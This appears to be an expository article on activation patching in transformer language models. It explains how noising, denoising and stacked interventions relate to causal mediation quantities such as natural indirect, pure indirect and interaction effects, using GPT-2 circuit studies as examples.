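# When Stacked Interventions in Neural Networks Support Causal Claims

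## Patching a network, and the question of what is held fixed

Activation patching is a method for finding out which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. The experimenter runs the network on an input, replaces some of its intermediate values with values from another run or source, and observes how the output changes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a trained network does in terms of its internal parts. Since about 2020, researchers have used activation patching, mostly on language models, to say which parts recall a fact, pick out a name or carry a social bias.

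Networks are convenient subjects for such experiments. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that an experimenter can run the same sentence through a network with and without an intervention, whereas a doctor cannot observe how the same patient fares both with and without a drug. According to an undated Stanford AI Lab post, anyone can work through the mathematics of a deep learning model step by step, because the model is a closed and deterministic system, but can still lack answers to the questions people ask about it.

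A single patching experiment shows how one output changes when one part of the network takes a particular value and the rest is in a certain state. Researchers often want to make broader claims, such as that a group of parts together carries out a task. To support such claims, they stack interventions by making several replacements, either together in one run or in sequence, with each added to those before it. The meaning of the results depends on what the experimenter held fixed.

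### The network as a graph of components

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each token position. Researchers call these running vectors the residual stream. Each layer of the network contains several attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). A head or an MLP reads the residual stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. If x is the residual stream as it enters a layer, a(x) the summed output of that layer's heads and m the function its MLP computes, then in GPT-2, leaving out a normalisation step, the stream that enters the next layer is

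x + a(x) + m(x + a(x)).

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, then writes a transformed copy of the information at the positions with high weight. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a high weight. An MLP works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the network turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit has a higher probability of coming next.

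One can draw the network as a graph. Its nodes are components, which are parts of the network whose activation (the values they output in a given run) an experimenter can replace. A component can be an attention head, an MLP layer, or a feature that some other method has extracted from the activations. An edge runs from each component to every later one that reads its output. Because layers add to the residual stream rather than overwrite it, a head in layer 2 has edges to layer 3, to layer 11 and to the network's output. Replacing one head's output therefore leaves many other routes open from the network's input to its output. Those routes, including the skip connection that carries the stream past each layer, make up the bypass of the patched component.

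### One patch, step by step

A language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use this prompt to explain how one would look for the components that deal with the landmark:

1. Choose a second prompt that differs in the one respect under study, such as "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the network on the Louvre prompt and store its activations.
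3. Run the network on the Colosseum prompt and record the output.
4. Run it on the Colosseum prompt again, but at one chosen component, say the MLP in a middle layer, discard the value the network has just computed and insert the stored one from the Louvre run.
5. Let the run continue. Every later component now recomputes its output from the changed residual stream.
6. Compare the output with that of the unpatched run, then repeat for the next component.

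*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the technique for people outside the field, summarizes the same procedure as two prompts and three forward passes. A forward pass is one run from input to output.

The second prompt determines what the experiment can detect. If "Il Colosseo è dentro" replaced the Louvre prompt, patching would locate components that encode the sentence's language. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" would locate components that determine which attribute the network retrieves. A component that encodes something common to both prompts, such as the fact that the answer is a place, has the same value in both runs, so patching it changes nothing, even if the behaviour depends heavily on it.

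Researchers also have to choose how to measure the output. They usually use the logit difference, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Components add vectors to the residual stream, and logits are close to a linear function of that stream, so the components' contributions roughly add up in logits but not in probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that adds 2 to a logit, which can raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference also cancels out the effect of components that raise both answers equally. However, if the unpatched run favours the wrong answer, a patch that merely damages the network will reduce the wrong answer's lead and look like an improvement, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers separately.

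In most experiments, the network shows the behaviour of interest on the original input, and the altered input removes or changes the information under study. The forward pass on the original input is the clean run, and the forward pass on the altered input is the corrupted run. Noising means copying activations from the corrupted run into the clean run to see which ones break the behaviour, and denoising means copying activations from the clean run into the corrupted run to see which ones restore it. The two measure different quantities, even for the same component and pair of prompts. A third procedure, ablation, removes a component's information by replacing its activations with an uninformative value, such as zero or an average over many inputs.

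Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, in which one patches a single component at a time to get ideas, from confirmatory patching, in which one patches many components at once to check a hypothesis. The hypothesis usually concerns a circuit, which is a subset of components, or of the connections between them, that supposedly carries out the behaviour being studied. To test it, the experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit and measures the circuit's faithfulness, meaning how closely the network's behaviour matches the original. Confirmatory tests are therefore stacked interventions, and can involve patching more than a hundred components in one run.

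### Early experiments

Vig and colleagues took the idea from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. They treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables and gender bias in GPT-2 as the outcome. For the prompt "The nurse said that", they measured the probability of "he" relative to "she", replaced "nurse" with "man", and then transferred single activations from the altered sentence to the original one, a procedure now called noising.

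In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) used the same operation, which they called an interchange intervention, to test hypotheses about the algorithm a network implements. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it begins by adding the first two and stores their sum at a certain location. We then run the network on (1, 2, 3), but replace the activation at that location with the one from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output must be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The hypothesis predicts the exact result of the patch, whereas Vig and colleagues had measured only the size of a patch's effect.

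Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) made denoising prominent in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", corrupted the subject by adding random noise to its embedding (the vector that stands for a token at the input), and then restored one internal state at a time to its clean value. Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points.

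All three studies used models that are now outdated. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and even its largest version, with about 1.5 billion parameters, is tiny by present standards. The results describe those models, but researchers still use the experimental designs and one of the test cases.

### Indirect object identification

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to find the whole circuit behind indirect object identification (IOI), a grammatical task, in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. A typical sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". A simple algorithm can solve the task by collecting the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains.

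GPT-2 small does this well. Over 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the repeated name by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. Wang and colleagues corrupted the input by substituting three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name occurs twice, so there is no right answer. If they had only swapped the roles and let Mary give the drink, the sentence would still have contained a repeated name, and they would have missed components that detect repetition as such.

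Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, including three heads they called "fuzzy", whose attention is less clear-cut. Each head's label in the table gives its layer number and its number within that layer.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and write its position |
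| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition by another route, using what the previous token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry that signal to the end of the sentence and reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names likewise but lower their logits |
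| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over some of the name movers' work when an experimenter ablates those |

The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John. Wang and colleagues could only guess at the purpose of the negative name movers, which may keep the network from being too confident when it is wrong.

When Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the 26-head circuit, the average logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit preserved 87% of the original. They did not intervene on the MLPs in these experiments. When they ablated all MLPs after the first layer in a separate test, the network could no longer do the task. The 87% figure therefore depends on leaving the MLPs in place.

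IOI has remained a common test case. *Interpretability in the Wild* provides a circuit to compare with, and the network's answer to a prompt can be scored by checking a single token. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which also uses GPT-2 small, gives both as reasons for using the task.

### What an experimenter may hold fixed

Every stacked experiment involves four choices, and published reports do not always spell them out.

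One choice is which input supplies the background. Suppose an experimenter patches S-inhibition head 7.3. In a noising experiment, the background comes from the clean input, so the other three S-inhibition heads still carry the clean signal about John to the name movers. In a denoising experiment, the background comes from the corrupted input, so head 7.3 is the only one of the four that carries the clean signal.

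In ordinary patching, all components downstream of the patch recompute, so the measured effect includes their responses. An experimenter can also freeze some of them at stored values. To find which heads affect the output without going through other heads, Wang and colleagues ran the clean input, gave one head its corrupted value and froze all other heads at their clean values. They let the MLPs recompute, so an effect they called "direct" may still have passed through an MLP. Meng and colleagues restored a clean state in the corrupted run while freezing the MLPs at that token at their corrupted values, and found that restoring a state in the lowest layers then had almost no effect. Freezing the attention modules instead caused no comparable loss. The effect of restoring the same state can therefore be large or almost zero, depending on which later components recompute.

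A head's measured effect also depends on which patches are already in place. Vig and colleagues selected groups of heads in two ways. One method took the heads with the largest individual effects. The other added one head at a time, choosing the head that contributed most given those already patched. Both can be reasonable, but a head may rank differently in each. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers only by ablating the name movers and then measuring every head again.

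One patch can also overwrite part of another's effect. If someone patches heads 7.3 and 9.9 in the same run, the value inserted at 9.9 replaces whatever 9.9 would have computed in response to the change at 7.3. The joint measurement therefore omits any influence that 7.3 has through 9.9.

The last choice is where the inserted values come from. An activation stored from a run on another input reflects what the earlier layers computed in that run. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that inserting a clean activation from a late layer can therefore restore the behaviour while the earlier components stay corrupted. Ablation values carry other information, or none. The value can also come from a run that was itself patched, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines recursive interchange interventions for this case. Wang and colleagues used such values to trace their circuit. They changed one head, saved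 what a later head would have received as a result, and inserted only that into a fresh run.

### From measurements to causal claims

Three inferences lead from experiments like these to the claims that researchers want to make.

The effects of patching components one at a time do not have to add up to the effect of patching them together. Vig and colleagues checked this for attention heads by comparing the sum of all single-head effects with the effect of patching every head at once. The two differed by between 0.7% and 11.3%, and they concluded that the heads worked largely independently. This is decent evidence about the total effect but weaker evidence about any particular pair of heads, because interactions in opposite directions can cancel out in the total.

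Evidence for each link in a chain also does not establish that influence passes along the whole chain. Working backwards from the output, Wang and colleagues found that the induction heads, among others, act through the S-inhibition heads, and that the previous token heads act through the induction heads. Both links can hold even if the previous token heads do not influence the S-inhibition heads through the induction heads, because the part of the induction heads' output that the S-inhibition heads use may not be the part that depends on the previous token heads. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that in neural networks we should by default expect dependence along links not to carry over to chains, because so many components feed each intermediate one.

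Finally, patching puts the network into a state that it would not have reached by itself on that input, and later components respond to that state. In GPT-2 small, the backup name movers contribute little to the answer "Mary" when the network runs undisturbed, but a good deal once the name movers are ablated. Someone who examined only the ablated network would correctly list the backup name movers among the main causes of its answer, but would be wrong to conclude the same about the original network.

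## What the effect of a single patch includes

The effect of a patch depends on what the bypass carries, which is clean information in a noising experiment and corrupted information in a denoising one. Medical statisticians dealt with the same dependence long before researchers began patching neural networks, and their definitions show how the two experiments differ.

### Direct and indirect effects

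*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) describes a drug that gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which may affect the disease itself or change how well the drug works. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through aspirin, the mediator. Holding aspirin at a fixed dose isolates the direct effect. The indirect effect can't be isolated the same way, because the direct route contains no variable to hold fixed. Pearl instead proposes withholding the drug but giving each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken with it. Any change in recovery then comes from the additional aspirin.

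This is a hypothetical inside a hypothetical, because it concerns how the patient would fare without the drug if they took as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. It is called a nested counterfactual, which *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (2021) defines as the response of one variable when an intervention sets another variable to the value it would have had under some other condition.

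A patching experiment has the same form. Let a be the clean input and a′ the corrupted one, and let M(a) and M(a′) be the values that component M takes on each. Noising gives Y(a, M(a′)), the output when the network runs on the clean input with M set to its corrupted value. Denoising gives Y(a′, M(a)), the output on the corrupted input with M set to its clean value. The unpatched outputs Y(a) and Y(a′) equal Y(a, M(a)) and Y(a′, M(a′)), because setting M to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing. Five quantities follow from these four outputs.

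| Quantity | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect (TE) | Y(a) − Y(a′) | Difference between the clean and corrupted runs |
| Natural indirect effect (NIE) | Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) | What the clean run loses when M alone becomes corrupted |
| Pure indirect effect (PIE) | Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′) | What the corrupted run gains when M alone becomes clean |
| Pure direct effect (PDE) | Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′) | What the corrupted run gains when everything except M becomes clean |
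| Interaction (INT) | Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′) | NIE minus PIE |

The total effect is the sum of the natural indirect effect (NIE) and the pure direct effect (PDE). The NIE is the sum of the pure indirect effect (PIE) and an interactive effect (INT), so the total effect is also PDE + PIE + INT. VanderWeele (2013) introduced this three-part breakdown in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*, showing that what researchers often treat as the indirect effect also includes the interactive effect.

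The definitions in the table follow VanderWeele. Pearl used "natural indirect effect" for the version that keeps the treatment at its baseline value, which is the PIE in the table. The word "pure" goes back to Robins and Greenland's *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (1992). They paired a pure direct effect with a "total" indirect effect, which is the NIE in the table (*Graphical models for mediation analysis*, 2018). Vig and colleagues adopted Pearl's formula but counted the altered sentence as the treatment and the original sentence as the baseline. They therefore measure the indirect effect by putting an altered activation into the original run. This is a noising effect, which matches the NIE in the table except for its sign and a scaling factor.

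### A worked example

Suppose that a component M and its bypass B both equal 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, and that the output is

Y = 2M + B + 3MB.

M contributes 2 by itself and B contributes 1. Another 3 units appear only when both carry clean information.

| Run | M | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Noising (M corrupted) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Denoising (M clean) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
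| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total effect is 6. Noising M lowers the output from 6 to 1, so the NIE is 5. Denoising M raises it from 0 to 2, so the PIE is 2. The pure direct effect is 1, and INT is 6 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 3.

Someone who ran only the noising experiment might report that M accounts for five sixths of the behaviour, while someone who ran only the denoising experiment might report a third. Both measurements would be correct, but they measure different things. Noising measures how much the working network loses when M alone receives the wrong information, which includes the 3 joint units because they are lost when M is corrupted. Denoising measures how much M can restore on its own, which excludes the joint units because B is still corrupted.

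Neither number is M's share of a fixed total. If the experimenter corrupts the bypass in the clean run and leaves M alone, the output falls from 6 to 2, a loss of 4. Adding that to M's loss of 5 gives 9, which is more than the total effect of 6 because it counts the joint units twice. Adding the two gains from the corrupted run gives only 2 + 1 = 3, because this leaves out the joint units. The two effects add up to the total only if one is measured from the clean run and the other from the corrupted run, as in 5 + 1 or 2 + 4. Pearl proved this relation in general, and noted that in linear models two effects measured from the same starting point also add up to the total.

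In some systems, one of the two experiments finds no effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example by Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates certain proteins and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither works without the other. This corresponds to Y = MB, where the PIE and PDE are both 0 and the total effect is 1, all of it interaction. Denoising M would suggest that M does not matter, whereas noising it would remove the whole effect. With Y = M + B − MB, either M or B alone is enough to bring the output to 1, so denoising M restores the whole effect, noising it changes nothing, and INT is −1. Heimersheim and Nanda compare these two situations to the AND and OR gates of a circuit.

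### Why mediation is harder to study in people

Nobody can directly observe Y(a, M(a′)) for a patient, because a treated person has the mediator value that comes with treatment. Robins and Greenland showed that randomising the exposure alone cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions, even in a crossover trial, where each person goes through both conditions in turn. Such a trial could reveal both M(a) and M(a′) for each person, but observing Y(a, M(a′)) would still require returning the person to the treated condition and imposing the mediator value from the untreated one.

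Researchers therefore usually combine averages from different groups:

E[Y(a, M(a′))] = Σₘ E[Y | a, m] · P(m | a′).

For each mediator value m, researchers take the average outcome among treated people with that value and weight it by how common the value is among untreated people. This calculation is valid under certain identification assumptions, conditions that must hold for a measured quantity to answer the causal question. Andrews and Didelez (2020) examine the most troublesome one in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*. It requires a person's outcome under treatment, with the mediator set to m, to be statistically independent of the mediator value that person would have without treatment. The outcome and the mediator value belong to different "worlds" because nobody is both treated and untreated at once.

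Andrews and Didelez give a hypothetical example of how this can fail. Knee replacement surgery may improve older people's quality of life partly by letting them walk faster. Suppose that a genetic marker slows people down by damaging the knee, an effect that surgery removes along with the joint. The marker also makes surgical wounds heal badly, and the scars lower quality of life without affecting walking speed. The marker then affects only walking speed in people without surgery and only quality of life in people who have had it. It doesn't distort the relation between the two in either group, so the usual checks for confounding would not reveal a problem. Yet people who would walk slowly without surgery are more likely to carry the marker, and so more likely to suffer from scarring if they had the operation. The formula leaves out that connection and may give a biased estimate.

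No trial on separate groups can rule this out. Andrews and Didelez write that researchers cannot verify the cross-world assumption, even in principle, without other assumptions that are just as problematic. Without the cross-world assumption or a replacement for it, even an unlimited sample can only narrow the effect to a range.

Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, construct a case in which a standard causal model correctly predicts the result of every possible experiment on the treatment, mediator and outcome but gives the wrong pure direct effect. Intervening on those three variables therefore cannot reveal the error. The pure direct effect does correspond to an experiment if one can add further variables to the causal graph and intervene on them, though Robins and Richardson warn that the required intervention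 is sometimes far-fetched.

A neural network comes with such a finer graph. The experimenter can insert M(a′) from the corrupted run into the clean one, and nothing else from the corrupted run affects the result. M(a′) is a list of numbers, so the nested counterfactual becomes an ordinary intervention that sets M to those numbers. *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* proves a general theorem for rewriting nested counterfactuals in terms of simpler ones, but the rewriting is trivial for a deterministic network and a known pair of inputs. Because the experimenter can run the cross-world case, no cross-world assumption is necessary.

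The remaining difficulty is choosing the estimand, the exact quantity a study aims to measure. Four forward passes give all five quantities in the table for one component. All components share the clean and corrupted runs, so measuring the 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes 290 passes per pair of prompts. Compute is therefore rarely a good reason to report only one quantity. The NIE is the relevant quantity for a claim that the network relies on a head when everything else works normally, and the PIE for a claim that the head can restore part of the behaviour by itself. No single number measures how much the head contributes "in itself", regardless of circumstances, unless INT is zero.

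Ablation with zeros or averages measures a different effect again. Pearl distinguishes natural effects, in which the mediator takes a value it would have had under one of the two treatments, from controlled effects, in which the experimenter sets the value. He imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect on this patient, who would take no aspirin if untreated, but it has a controlled direct effect at any aspirin dose that makes the drug work. In the worked example, ablating M to an average value of 0.5 in the clean run would lower the output from 6 to 3.5, a loss of 2.5 that matches neither the NIE nor the PIE.

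### Interaction inside a transformer

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, apply these definitions to transformers. A patched attention head's bypass consists of the residual stream entering the layer and the other heads in that layer. For an MLP in a GPT-2-style model, the bypass is the stream entering the MLP. In both cases the network adds the component's output to what the bypass carries, and all later layers compute from the sum. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that denoising a single component gives its PIE, while noising gives PIE + INT. They describe noising as the current default for measuring a component's importance, and conclude that interaction has been present in every activation patching study.

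The result is an algebraic identity, so it holds exactly for every pair of prompts and requires no assumption about what the later layers do. Its interpretation is more open to dispute. Both experiments change only the component and hold the bypass in a particular state, so the PIE depends on the corrupted background just as the NIE depends on the clean one. Yet Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe the PIE as the effect that flows exclusively through the component, and the NIE as that effect with something added. If the experimenter swapped the "clean" and "corrupted" labels, the NIE and PIE would swap values and change sign, while INT would stay the same. For IOI prompts that differ only in which of two people gives the drink, these labels are arbitrary.

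Vaidyanathan and colleagues do not recommend replacing the NIE with the PIE. They find that ranking heads in GPT-2 small by either measure places some important ones far too low. They agree with Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), who argue in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that mediated interaction, which statisticians often treat as a nuisance, can be informative in medicine.

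### Interaction as curvature

For a mediator that takes only the values 0 and 1, *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* expresses INT as the treatment's effect on the mediator multiplied by how much the mediator's effect on the outcome depends on the treatment. If either factor is zero, INT is zero. Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive a counterpart to this formula for the continuous activations of a transformer.

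Let z be the residual stream to which the component writes, and let Ψ(z) be everything that happens afterwards, up to and including the output metric. Changing the input from corrupted to clean changes the component's output by δ_M and the bypass by δ_B. If z′ is the stream in the corrupted run, the four runs correspond to four points:

- z′ in the corrupted run
- z′ + δ_M after denoising
- z′ + δ_B after noising
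- z′ + δ_M + δ_B in the clean run.

These are the corners of a parallelogram P. The PIE is the change in Ψ along one side, from z′ to z′ + δ_M. The NIE is the change along the opposite side, which runs in the same direction from z′ + δ_B. The two can differ only if the slope of Ψ in the direction of δ_M changes as one moves in the direction of δ_B. The rate at which a slope changes is a second derivative, and the matrix of all second derivatives of a function is its Hessian. Adding up these changes over the whole parallelogram gives

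INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where H̄ is the Hessian of Ψ averaged over P. It follows that

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · max ‖∇²Ψ(z)‖,

where the maximum runs over all points z in P, and ‖∇²Ψ(z)‖ is the strongest curvature of Ψ in any direction at that point. In the worked example, M and B each change by 1 and the mixed second derivative is 3 everywhere, so INT = 1 × 3 × 1 = 3, exactly at the bound.

Interaction is common because the network adds the outputs of M and B together, so any later step that is nonlinear in a direction to which both contribute will make them interact. They don't need a special joint function, such as the 3MB term. For example, if the later layers only squared the sum, so that Y = (M + B)², the four outputs would be 4, 1, 1 and 0, and INT would be 2.

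Vaidyanathan and colleagues give two conditions, each of which guarantees that INT is zero:

- The change of input leaves either the component or its bypass unaffected, so δ_M or δ_B is zero.
- Over the parallelogram, Ψ is the sum of one function that depends only on how far the component has moved and another that depends only on how far the bypass has moved.

The second condition holds whenever Ψ is affine on P, meaning linear apart from a constant. It can also hold for curved functions such as Y = M² + B, whose curvature doesn't link M with B. Neither condition is necessary, because curvature of opposite signs in different parts of P can cancel out. An INT of zero for one pair of prompts therefore doesn't guarantee an INT of zero for another.

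The curvature formula requires Ψ to be smooth, which is true of the activation functions and normalisation steps in the models that Vaidyanathan and colleagues discuss. The two conditions do not depend on smoothness. The bound is useful for showing what to examine, namely how much the activations differ between the two inputs and how the later layers combine them. It is impractical for calculating INT, because finding the strongest curvature of many layers is much harder than making four forward passes.

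The output metric also matters because it is part of Ψ, so a claim that two parts of a network interact is incomplete unless it specifies the scale. Contributions that add in a logit difference, and so do not interact on that scale, multiply in the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. If each alone makes the ratio ten times larger, both together make it a hundred times larger. From a starting ratio of 1, the total effect is 99, the two separate effects are 9 each, and INT is 81. The same issue arises in statistics with medical outcomes. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* points out that mediation effects can be expressed as differences that add or as ratios that multiply.

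To check the formula on a real network, Vaidyanathan and colleagues took six heads from the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small and moved each head's patched activation gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one. The magnitude of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, as expected if the average curvature stayed roughly constant. INT was positive for some heads and negative for others. The test varied only the component's side of the formula and held δ_B fixed.

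### How much the two rankings disagree

If INT were small everywhere, or shifted all components equally, researchers could use noising and denoising interchangeably to decide which components matter most. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by ranking every attention head by its average NIE and again by its average PIE, then comparing the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. In GPT-2 small, the correlation ranged from nearly 1 to about 0.5.

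| Task | Difference between the two prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names trade places | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | A word that bears on gender changes | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | The last two digits of a year become 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names replace the originals | 0.509 |

Greater-Than prompts look like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any number above 32 is a sensible continuation. In larger versions of GPT-2, the correlation fell further. GPT-2 medium had a correlation of only 0.15 on IOI, and GPT-2 XL had one of 0.10 on Greater-Than, so a head's place in one ranking barely predicts its place in the other. The study also covered models from the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, which are newer than GPT-2 but well behind the models of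 2026.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to the similarity of the prompts. In their account, the closer the clean and corrupted inputs are in meaning, the less the activations change and the smaller the bound on INT. The two IOI rows are the best evidence for this, because they share a model and task and differ only in the corruption. Comparisons between tasks are harder to interpret because the tasks also differ in their output metrics and the computation they require. The prompts in a Greater-Than pair differ by only two digits, yet the correlation is still low. Either similar wording doesn't reliably produce similar activations, or the later layers are more strongly curved for this task.

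The rank correlation also weights every head equally. If most heads have effects near zero, their order is partly due to chance, and the coefficient can be low even when noising and denoising rank the same heads highest. This cannot fully explain the low correlation for IOI, because some of the heads with the largest effects under noising have effects close to zero under denoising.

A high correlation between the two rankings can also be misleading, because both may miss the same heads. For example, swapping the names in an IOI prompt makes the rankings more similar partly because neither then picks up the heads that only detect repetition.

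These results help explain why Vig and colleagues could work without an interaction term. They found that the total effect on gender bias was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which they called surprising for a nonlinear model. Since they measured both effects from the same baseline, the difference between the total effect and that sum is exactly the interaction, so the interaction was small. For attention heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and changed "she" to "he". Changing one pronoun makes little difference to most activations, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that this kept the interaction small.

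The choice of metric probably helped too. Vig and colleagues measured bias as a ratio of probabilities, and on these sentences the total effect in GPT-2 small was 0.25, a 25% change in the ratio. For changes that small, multiplying and adding give nearly the same result. Two effects of 10%, for example, combine to 21% if they multiply and 20% if they add. On their other dataset, which replaced words like "nurse" with "man", the average total effect in the same model was 112. This approximation doesn't hold for effects that large, so it can't justify ignoring interaction there.

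### What compiled models leave out

To test whether a method identifies the right components, researchers need networks whose workings they already know. One source is Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the correct circuit follows from the program. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured INT in all 129 Tracr programs in the repository of InterpBench, a benchmark for interpretability methods. In 99 of them, INT was below 0.00001 in magnitude for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching the component changed the output.

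This is because Tracr stores each variable of the program in its own subspace of the residual stream, orthogonal to the others, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching a component therefore affects only the operations that use its output. INT can be nonzero only if one of those operations also uses another variable that changes between the two inputs, for example when a program compares two counts and the corruption alters both. Otherwise, the contributions of the component and its bypass add up.

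This limits what benchmarks built on compiled models can establish. When INT is zero, noising and denoising give a component the same score, so the choice between them cannot affect the ranking. A method that relies on either score may do well on such a benchmark and still overlook important heads in GPT-2, where the scores diverge. The benchmark can still expose other faults, such as a crude approximation to the patching effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that compiled models probably do not reproduce the interactions found in trained transformers. The 30 programs with some interaction would be more informative on this point, particularly if benchmark designers reported their results separately from those of the other 99.

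## From single patches to patches in combination

Noising one component at a time gives each component's NIE, but tests of a circuit patch many components at once. Two components, A and B, are the simplest case for seeing how well the single effects predict the joint effect.

Let Y(S) be the output of a clean run in which the experimenter gives every component in the set S its corrupted value, and let Y(∅) be the output of the unpatched clean run. The loss from patching S is then E(S) = Y(∅) − Y(S). For a single component, this loss is the NIE. For a pair, the cross-interaction is whatever the two single losses leave unexplained:

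xINT(A, B) = E(A, B) − E(A) − E(B).

Moving E(B) to the other side gives E(A, B) − E(B) = E(A) + xINT(A, B). The left side is the loss from patching A when B is already corrupted, so xINT is how much corrupting B changes A's effect. It is also how much corrupting A changes B's effect. Each component matters more when the other is corrupted if xINT is positive, and less if it is negative.

With three components, the single effects and the three pairwise terms may still not add up to the joint loss. The remainder is a three-way cross-interaction. In general, a set's xINT is what remains of its joint loss after one subtracts the single effects of its members and the xINT of every smaller subset. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that, for any set S,

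E(S) = Σ NIE(M) + Σ xINT(T),

where the first sum runs over the components M in S, and the second over all subsets T of S with two or more members. Each term of the second sum is

xINT(T) = −Σ (−1)^(|T|−|R|) Y(R),

with R running over all subsets of T, including the empty set and T itself. The proof counts how often each output Y(R) occurs once all the terms are written out. If R is neither empty nor the whole of S, and k members of S lie outside it, the occurrences have alternating signs and sum to (1 − 1)^k = 0. Only Y(∅) and Y(S) survive, and their difference is the joint loss.

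Like the formula for a single component, this is an algebraic identity that holds for any network. The single effects add up to the joint effect exactly when the cross-interactions sum to zero. This happens whenever the effect of patching each component does not depend on which others are patched, because every xINT is then zero. It can also happen when cross-interactions of opposite sign cancel.

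Each NIE in the sum still contains the component's interaction with its own bypass (INT). Measuring INT for every component does not reveal the cross-interactions, which appear only when the experimenter patches several components in one run, as faithfulness tests always do. The drop these tests measure is the joint loss E of all the components outside the circuit (118 heads for the IOI circuit). Each of those heads could have a negligible effect alone even if their combined effect is large.

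### AND, OR and chains

Suppose components A and B both equal 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Three simple outputs all fall from 1 to 0 when the experimenter noises both, but they respond differently to single patches.

| Output | Loss from A alone | Loss from B alone | Joint loss | xINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(A, B) | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| AB | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| (A + B)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

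When the output is max(A, B), either component can sustain it, so neither seems to matter until both are removed. Removing either component from the product AB already eliminates the output, so a second patch has no further effect.

The first two rows match the OR and AND circuits that Heimersheim and Nanda describe. Noising one component at a time fails to reveal the inputs of an OR circuit, just as it fails to reveal a component and its bypass, and denoising one at a time fails to reveal the inputs of an AND circuit. A third component that receives both inputs and passes the result to the output shows an effect whether it is noised or denoised.

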